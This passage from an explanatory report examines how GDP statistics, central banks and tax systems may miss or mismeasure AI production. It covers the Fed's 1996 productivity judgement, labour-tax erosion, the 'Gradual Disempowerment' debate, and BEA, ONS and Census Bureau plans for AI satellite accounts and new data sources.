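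Faster growth also raises the interest rate that suits the economy in normal times, because firms want to invest more and households expect higher incomes. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If the normal rate rises by 2 points and the bank misses that as well, its rate is 1 point too low after one year, correct after two and 2 points too high after four. CBO's rule of thumb may be wrong for AI, because foreign money could flow in and hold rates down, or spending on computers and power stations could push them up further. Even the direction of the bank's mistake is therefore hard to predict.

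If the accounts missed the extra growth altogether, the bank would judge the gap correctly, because recorded output would grow by 2 per cent, in line with the bank's estimate of capacity. The error would appear in measured inflation instead. If total spending grows by 6 per cent, of which 4 points are real growth and 2 are inflation, accounts that record only 2 points of growth will show 4 per cent inflation. Taylor's formula would then set the rate 3 points too high. An error that large is very unlikely, because central banks mostly watch consumer prices and households spend little of their money on AI.

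### The Federal Reserve in 1996

The Federal Reserve faced a similar problem in September 1996. Unemployment was just over 5 per cent, which many of its economists thought low enough to push up inflation, and official figures showed slow productivity growth. Several policymakers wanted to raise interest rates. The chair, Alan Greenspan, suspected that the productivity figures were wrong.

He had noticed that the official data were inconsistent. Suppose hourly pay rises by 3.5 per cent and output per hour by 1 per cent, so the labour cost of each product rises by about 2.5 per cent. If firms raise prices by only 1.5 per cent, their profit margins should shrink. But American firms were reporting healthy profits. For margins to hold steady in this example, output per hour would have to grow by about 2 per cent.

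Two Fed economists, Lawrence Slifman and Carol Corrado, split the productivity figures by type of business. The data implied that productivity had been falling for years in unincorporated businesses, many of them in services. This was hard to believe because those businesses were making money.

The Fed left its rate at 5.25 per cent that month and raised it only once, by a quarter of a point, in the next two years. Unemployment fell to about 4 per cent by 2000, while inflation excluding food and energy stayed below 3 per cent. Later data confirmed that productivity growth had picked up after 1995.

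So a central bank can work around a bad statistic if it has other figures and knows how they are connected. But this is only one success, and Greenspan was partly lucky, because a strong dollar and cheap imports also held prices down. In the 1970s, officials believed in capacity that did not exist, and trusting in hidden growth as Greenspan did would have made things worse.

### What central bankers said in 2026

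Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, has made a case much like Greenspan's. He has argued that AI could let the economy grow without adding to inflation, which might allow lower interest rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). At the Jackson Hole conference, he said that the "potential for substantially higher growth is on the rise" (Fox Business, *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices*).

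In a speech in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh gave more time to the risks. AI might put many people out of work, or its returns might disappoint investors and send share prices down. Fed staff have begun to work through different scenarios. He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data-centre construction for rising prices. Figures published a week earlier had shown inflation speeding up in October, and many members of the rate-setting committee had signalled support for further rate increases.

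Warsh and his colleagues could both be right, because a data centre adds to demand while builders are working on it and to capacity only once it is running. An AI boom could therefore justify higher rates now and lower rates later. Greenspan's reasoning supports holding rates down less strongly in 2026 than it did in 1996, when inflation was not accelerating.

Korinek and McKelvey worry most that AI's growth could appear in GDP abruptly once AI competes with workers, and that a central bank used to slow growth and falling prices would then react late. They also expect data centres' demand for electricity, equipment and skilled workers to raise the normal interest rate before conventional statistics show it clearly. Better data on computing would give central banks some warning, but would not show when AI will become good enough to replace workers.

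### When the wage bill shrinks

Governments depend heavily on taxing work. Personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly two-thirds of all tax revenue in the United States and Germany, somewhat more than half in France and Japan, and about half in the United Kingdom, according to OECD revenue statistics. Those shares include some income tax on dividends and interest, but most of the money comes from pay.

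Korinek and McKelvey argue that a finance ministry that bases ten-year forecasts on conventional data will underestimate the chance of suddenly losing this revenue. It would then be unprepared to replace the money, for example with a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. They also argue that governments must be able to detect a windfall in order to share it.

Suppose national income is 1,000, and the government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. AI then cuts labour's share of national income from 60 to 45 per cent, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030.

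| | Tax on labour | Tax on capital | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Labour share 45% | 135 | 82.5 | 217.5 |
| Labour share 45%, half of the extra profit booked abroad | 135 | 71.3 | 206.3 |

Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* notes that most OECD countries do tax labour considerably more heavily than capital, and that a government may be unable to tax the profits of AI companies based in other countries. Growth could make up the loss. If all the profit stays in the country, national income has to grow by 10 per cent to bring revenue back to 240, and in the same extreme scenario growth peaks at 15.4 per cent a year. But the government would also be paying benefits to many more unemployed people.

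Poor measurement does not cause the loss in this example. Governments measure wages better than most things, because employers report them to the tax authorities throughout the year, so ministries would see the tax base shrinking as it happened. Forecasting the decline is harder, and Korinek and McKelvey's measures would help with that only if growth in computing predicts how many jobs AI will replace, which nobody has yet shown.

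Forecasts also depend on assumptions that production statistics cannot settle, such as how much AI will raise future productivity. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the business sector over the next decade. Dynan and colleagues calculated that if AI added another 0.5 points a year for 30 years and everyone's income rose in proportion, GDP would be 16 per cent higher and federal debt would reach 136 per cent of GDP instead of 175 per cent.

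Of that 39-point improvement, 30 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from revenue rising relative to GDP. Under current law, for example, pensions already in payment rise with prices, not wages. If Congress kept most spending at its usual share of GDP, as it has tended to do, much of the improvement would disappear. In the most disruptive of the four scenarios, productivity growth rises by one percentage point, but unemployment is 2 points higher, 4 per cent of adults leave the labour force, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Even with perfect GDP figures, a finance ministry would not know which scenario to plan for.

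### Seeing without controlling

Control theory distinguishes observability from controllability, which means that an engineer can bring a system to a chosen state with the available instruments. A system can be observable without being controllable, as when a driver sees the road clearly but the steering wheel has come loose. Similarly, in the tax example above, the government loses revenue even though every row of the accounts is correct.

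Interest rates could lose some of their effect in a similar way. A rack of AI chips cost about $4.5 million in 2025 and rented for at least $6.6 million a year. If its owner borrows the full price, a 2-percentage-point rise in interest rates costs an extra $90,000 a year, or about 1.4 per cent of the rent. The same rise costs a family with a $300,000 mortgage up to $6,000 a year, which may be a tenth of its income. Higher rates will therefore stop people from buying houses well before they stop companies from buying chips.

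Suppose each extra point on the interest rate reduces ordinary spending by 1 per cent and spending on AI by 0.1 per cent. If AI makes up 5 per cent of all spending, the central bank can cut the total by 1 per cent with a rise of about 1.05 points. If AI makes up half, it needs

$$\frac{1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 1.8$$

points, and ordinary spending falls by 1.8 per cent. The bank can still control total spending, but households and ordinary firms bear almost all of the cost. This effect may not last. As companies install more racks, rents should fall towards the cost of providing them, and borrowing costs will matter more.

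Governments could also introduce new taxes, such as one on computing. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing was $219 billion in 2025, so a 10 per cent tax would have raised at most $22 billion, or about 0.4 per cent of federal revenue. Such a tax cannot yet replace taxes on wages. It would also make measurement more important, because a government cannot plan around a tax whose base it has not measured. Korinek and McKelvey point out that official statistics cannot currently show how much any tax on AI would raise.

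### "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy even if no AI system tries to seize power. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. The economy mostly makes what people want because people have money to spend, and most of them have money because employers need their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition will push firms to hand over jobs and decisions to it. As pay shrinks, people will have less power as consumers, and more production will serve whoever controls the income from AI.

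The paper separates relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities. The first could lead to the second. Suppose households' income rises from 100 to 110 while spending by automated companies rises from 50 to 1,000. If households and companies spend the same share of their money on land, and the amount of land is fixed, households' share of the land falls from two-thirds to about a tenth. GDP rises more than sevenfold, and the national accounts may record the whole increase correctly.

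Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen to the state. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have more reason to educate and listen to them than governments funded by oil revenue. They suggest that taxes on AI profits could weaken this incentive in the same way. Redistributing those profits would support people's incomes, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The government might then have more control over the economy than it has today, while its citizens had less.

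Better statistics would not prevent any of this, although they might reveal it. In its first group of remedies, the paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

### The critics and the replies

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI systems, because developers can copy good models cheaply, and he sees no reason why AIs in China and America would collude against humanity. His question about control is fair, since no one planned the Industrial Revolution. His point about collusion is weaker, because the paper's mechanism works through ordinary competition, without collusion.

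The researcher Tom Davidson makes a more damaging objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. If wages disappear, he argues, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. Davidson accepts that a small group of people could end up with most of the wealth and power, but he does not see why that group would also lose control unless its AI systems were working against its interests. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help.

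The paper's authors have replied that owning capital is less secure than being able to work. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension cannot. People would rely on the state for property rights and redistribution just as it stopped relying on them. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit calls this kind of argument a shell game, because each critic relies on one part of society to protect another when the declining need for people weakens all of them at once.

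They also compare future owners to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes he does not control. But English kings did not lose their power gradually and without noticing, since Parliament's supporters executed one and drove another into exile.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) suggests why AI might meet similar resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that in the paper every feedback loop makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict to start early, because people will react to what they think AI is about to do. Public opinion gives this some support. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Dynan and colleagues, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

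"Gradual Disempowerment" considers whether people would notice and resist, but argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither side has a model that shows which force would be stronger. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but that is a personal judgement.

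On the narrower question of whether governments can steer the economy, Davidson's objection is convincing as long as they can tax capital income and enforce the law against AI companies. Both powers depend more on politics than on the accuracy of GDP. The reply to his objection is strongest when applied to people who own nothing and can bargain only with their work.

### When companies know more than the state

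AI companies hold much of the information that officials would need, including how they divide their computing between research and customers, what margins they earn and which industries use their models most. Korinek and McKelvey had almost no data on how the companies divide their computing and little on their margins.

Federal Reserve economists rely partly on private sources. To judge how many Americans use open models, which anyone can download and run, Carollo and colleagues drew on a poll by Epoch AI, spending records from the payments company Ramp, and traffic through two marketplaces for developers. Fewer than 6 per cent of AI users in the poll used an open model, and Ramp's figure for businesses was also below 6 per cent. Open models were gaining share quickly on the marketplaces, whose customers are unusually heavy users. Each source covers only its own customers or respondents,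 so officials can't tell how far ahead of everyone else the marketplaces' customers are in adopting open models.

Private data are still useful, but the people who supply them may have a stake in what officials do next. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives described large productivity gains at the Fed's November conference, while the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's effect on the economy. The executives may be right about the gains. Greenspan also listened to executives in the 1990s, but he could compare their accounts with official data on wages, prices and profits. *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Warsh set up a task force in June 2026 to examine the Fed's reliance on existing data sources.

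A government can also demand the information. Kuznets built part of his first estimate from accounts that railways had to file with their regulator, and American law already requires companies to answer the main economic censuses. Congress could make AI developers report their computing and sales in the same way. The United States is unusually well placed to do this because many of the leading developers are based there. A country that buys its AI from abroad can ask its own firms what they spend, but it has much less power to make a foreign developer disclose what its models are doing or what they cost to run.

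## What are statistical agencies doing to make AI production visible?

The American and British statistical offices are designing satellite accounts for AI, which would regroup existing figures without changing GDP. Official statistics have no separate industry category for AI because many sectors produce AI and AI services, as BEA (2026) explained in June.

### How to build an AI satellite account

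*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) describes how BEA would measure AI production. BEA would start from the supply and use tables and decide which products count as AI. It would then estimate how much of each product category is AI, because no category covers AI alone. The level of detail in the tables varies, with separate entries for three types of powered circular saw blade but only one for engineering services. Finally, BEA would work out which industries made the AI products and how much value each industry added.

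Suppose a country has four relevant categories:

| | Total output | AI share | AI output | Inputs used to make it | AI value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | 50% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Cloud computing | 200 | 40% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Software | 400 | 25% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Research | 100 | 20% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 800 | | 250 | 105 | 145 |

If makers of AI software spend 30 of their 40 on AI cloud computing, adding up AI output counts that 30 twice. Summing value added counts it once and puts the AI economy at 145.

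That total depends heavily on statisticians' choices. If they attributed 15 per cent of software to AI instead of 25 per cent, it would be 121. If they kept the 25 per cent share but also included data-centre construction, which added 40, it would be 185.

Compilers rarely know what the AI part of an industry buys, so for the inputs column they also tend to assume that it uses inputs in the same proportion as the rest of the industry. This would badly overstate the value added of the loss-making chatbot company described earlier, which earned 100 from subscribers and paid 150 to rent computers. At the software industry's usual ratio, its value added would be 60 instead of the actual −50. GDP would still be right, but the account would attribute to AI 110 of value added that ordinary software companies had produced.

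The account also has to track products instead of industries, because some firms build AI for themselves. In one of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer service application. In another, the company develops the application itself, spending $50 on research and $50 on writing the software. GDP rises by $100 either way, because all the spending counts as investment. But in the second case all the value added appears in telecommunications, and an analyst looking only at the software industry would miss it.

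Even a perfect account of this kind would measure the production of AI but not its benefits to users. If an AI code generator saves a software designer time, the gain is part of the designer's profit, and the tables cannot separate it from the rest of that profit.

### The American estimates

BEA's director, Arora, promised in June that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora 2026). It is unclear whether the agency had published them by early December. Arora named data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use among the activities that contribute to AI production. That list is broader than the coverage of the 2025 paper, which concentrated on chips, software, computer services and research. In the example above, adding construction raised the total by more than a quarter, so anyone comparing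 BEA's figure with another estimate will need to check what each includes.

The AI shares are harder to determine than the scope. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) reviews the possible sources, none of which measures the shares directly. Trade statistics have dozens of semiconductor categories, but these mix AI chips with others. The data firm IDC sells revenue figures for AI hardware and software, which BEA may not be able to afford. Financial reports from Nvidia and other listed companies are free, but they mostly describe worldwide sales. Wage data show how many data scientists the software industry employs, but not how much of their work is on AI. A National Science Foundation survey in 2019 found 2,590 companies that spent money on AI research, but the foundation has not asked about AI consistently since.

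The need for such data is growing. Carollo and colleagues found that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output.

BEA has built a similar account for the digital economy, which it estimated at 10.0 per cent of GDP in 2022. But the latest estimates listed on BEA's *Digital Economy* page date from December 2023 and stop at 2022, and an AI account that fell four years behind would be of little use.

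### The British account

ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes the British plan as of September 2026. ONS has chosen several product categories and explained its reasons, but has not yet compiled the account. It intends to track the production and use of AI, as well as investment in it. The problems it lists include residency and economic ownership.

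Residency matters because one payment can cover production in several countries, and the bill may not show each country's share. The German firm, for example, used an American model in a Norwegian data centre.

Who owns an asset affects which industry is recorded as investing in it. ONS's *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026) defines the economic owner as whoever bears the risks and receives the benefits of using the asset. Suppose a property company spends 40 on a data centre's building and cooling, and a cloud company spends 60 on the servers inside. ONS records 40 of investment in real estate and 60 in information services. If the cloud company instead rents the servers from a finance company that keeps the risks, ONS records the 60 in finance and nothing in information services.

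A new industrial classification will not solve this. ONS plans to use it in the national accounts from 2031 at the earliest, and even then will classify each reporting business by its main activity, so a property company that owns data centres will still count as a property company.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) identifies individual companies instead of relying on industry codes. Its *Digital and technologies economic statistics technical report* counts 10,972 companies in frontier technologies and another 96,110 in the wider digital sector. This method works well for specialist firms, but it can miss AI that a bank builds for itself and include a technology company's unrelated work. For AI alone, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* gives revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion, the latter about 0.4 per cent of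 GDP.

*Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper, offers a method for comparing countries that have no AI account. It uses published data to estimate public and private AI investment in European Union members, divided into skills, research, data and equipment, and other intellectual property. The total is not comparable with investment in GDP because it includes spending on training, which the national accounts treat as an intermediate input. The method also doesn't measure the output that AI investment produces.

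### What other data would add

Researchers outside the agencies have proposed collecting other kinds of data. Suppose an insurer with 30 claims clerks buys an AI service for $2 million a year, and the time a clerk spends on each claim falls from 30 minutes to 10. Ten clerks keep processing claims, eight move to helping customers, and twelve lose their jobs. Each kind of data would show a different part of this change.

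| Source | What it would show |
|---|---|
| AI satellite account | Insurers spent $2 million more on AI services |
| AI providers' usage records | How heavily the insurer used the service each week |
| Surveys linked to employment records | An insurer that uses AI now has 18 clerks instead of 30 |
| Data on tasks and processes | A claim takes 10 minutes, and eight clerks do different work |
| Electricity meters | Slightly higher use at a data centre, perhaps abroad |

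Brookings proposes an index based on usage records. AI companies already count the tokens their models process, and the index would convert these counts into a common unit and report them by industry and region. It would be available almost immediately, and firms would not have to fill out another questionnaire.

Models' answers have been getting longer, so a token index could rise without any increase in useful output. Converting tokens between models corrects this only if the conversion also adjusts for longer answers.

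Brookings suggests that when productivity and AI use jump together in an industry, the technology is the likely cause. That inference is too strong, because a booming industry may have both for other reasons. Brookings also argues that heavy AI use alongside weak productivity could mean the benefits are taking forms GDP misses, but it could equally mean that the AI isn't helping much.

Another difficulty is that AI companies probably cannot assign their customers to industries, because a customer is often a whole firm, while statisticians classify each workplace. Goldschlag describes this problem in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. The essay recommends that AI companies share customer information with statistical agencies, which could match it to their own confidential records.

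Most of Goldschlag's eleven recommendations build on existing surveys and records. The Census Bureau would ask detailed questions about AI every year, add workers' occupations to its quarterly employment data, and link those data to the firms that report using AI. Researchers could then see whether these firms hire fewer clerks than others, though they would still have to rule out other causes, such as the spread of remote work.

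In the 2025 round of its main annual business survey, the Census Bureau is due to ask firms in many sectors what they spend on AI. This may be the most useful change for the national accounts, because the answers would help fill the AI row of the use table. As of mid-2026, though, the latest published results from the survey were for 2023.

Firms are better at reporting what they do with AI than at explaining its effects. TechInformed reports that the BEA compared businesses' forecasts with later results and found that just over 20 per cent expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, while just over 21 per cent were using it by the second quarter of 2026. But early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

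Coyle and Poquiz want statisticians to collect data on how work is done inside firms. Their example is a newspaper where AI drafts routine articles and a smaller team of editors checks them. Official statistics show fewer journalists, but not that the remaining journalists' work has changed. They suggest indicators such as questions about tasks in labour force surveys, diaries of time use at work, and firms' own records of production times. For households, they suggest logs from smart devices.

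Such indicators could help explain gains that growth accounting leaves unexplained. When the airline Qantas uses AI to choose flight routes, for instance, the accounts show lower fuel purchases but not the reason for them. However, statisticians cannot add minutes per claim to fuel per flight to get a national figure, so detailed studies of a few industries would be more practical than a survey of the whole economy.

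### Electricity and computing capacity

Electricity records cover the computers behind free chatbots as well as paid ones. British officials matched meter readings to data centres that serve outside customers. These centres used about 4.5 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 2 per cent of the electricity Great Britain took from the grid. Their use had grown by 41 per cent since 2020, and counting buildings would have missed most of that growth, because the number of centres rose by only 8 per cent, from 221 to 239.

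But the meters do not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, and the study left out data centres that firms run only for themselves. Electricity data also show where the computers are but not who uses them, so a country that bought all its AI from abroad would seem to use none.

Computing capacity is a better guide to production than spending on electricity because it reflects improvements in chips, and it grew much faster in Korinek and McKelvey's figures. Neither measure reflects improvements in the models. Federal Reserve (2026) economists track these separately by the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has been doubling every several months, but it indicates what AI could do rather than the work people pay for.

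Physical data are most useful as a check on the accounts. If data centres' electricity use doubled in a year while recorded AI output stayed flat, statisticians would have good reason to look for unrecorded sales.

### Why progress is slow

Definitions of AI go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 per cent. Published estimates of how many American businesses used AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 per cent, partly because researchers asked different questions of different samples. Asking both the old and new questions for a while would show how much of a change came from the wording, but would cost more.

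Confidentiality limits what agencies can publish. Goldschlag found that about 28 per cent of state-level figures on business AI use from 2023 to 2025 were missing because they might have revealed information about individual respondents. The problem could be worse for AI production. If only two companies in a country sold access to advanced models, either could subtract its own sales from the published total and learn its rival's.

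More questions also mean more work for businesses, and only about 10 to 15 per cent of firms now answer the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. Using AI companies' records would move the work to a handful of firms, but they would have to agree or Congress would have to compel them.

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Building a future ready evidence base in the UK*, ONS's funding has been broadly flat in real terms since 2020, despite sharply rising demand for its statistics. Any new AI account must compete for funding with repairs to the labour force survey.

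Highfill and colleagues warn that new government data on AI would take many years to become available. BEA began counting software as investment only after businesses had been buying it for decades, and countries are not due to adopt SNA 2025, which includes a category for AI, until 2029 or 2030.

### Better categories or a headline number?

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge statistical agencies to start building AI satellite accounts now. A headline total from these accounts would attract attention and perhaps funding, but if compilers have to guess the AI shares, it will be only as accurate as their guesses. New product categories for AI chips, rented AI computing and access to models would let agencies replace many of those guesses with figures from buyers and sellers.

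Such categories would also improve the main accounts. Statisticians could give AI computing its own price index, separate AI servers from office computers in trade figures, and see which industries buy AI. Researchers who disagreed about whether to include data-centre construction could each calculate their own total. A modest first step would be to split existing categories, such as the one in British and EU statistics that combines software research with copies of finished software. Coyle and Poquiz say that separating these two is the minimum needed.

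Corrado objects to an AI category because companies build AI into ordinary products. That objection applies to an assistant inside a word processor, but it is much weaker for chips, rented computing and direct access to models, which sellers usually price separately. A new industry code also does little when a company's main business is something else, as British data centres show. Agencies would learn more by asking firms what they buy and sell.

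BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* asks whether new technologies require a paradigm shift in economic statistics or only targeted data collection. For AI production, targeted collection looks like the better place to start. An experimental total would still help find errors, because AI sales should match what firms, households, governments and foreign customers spend on AI, after allowing for imports. BEA would need to publish the AI share it assumed for each category so that others could check the total.
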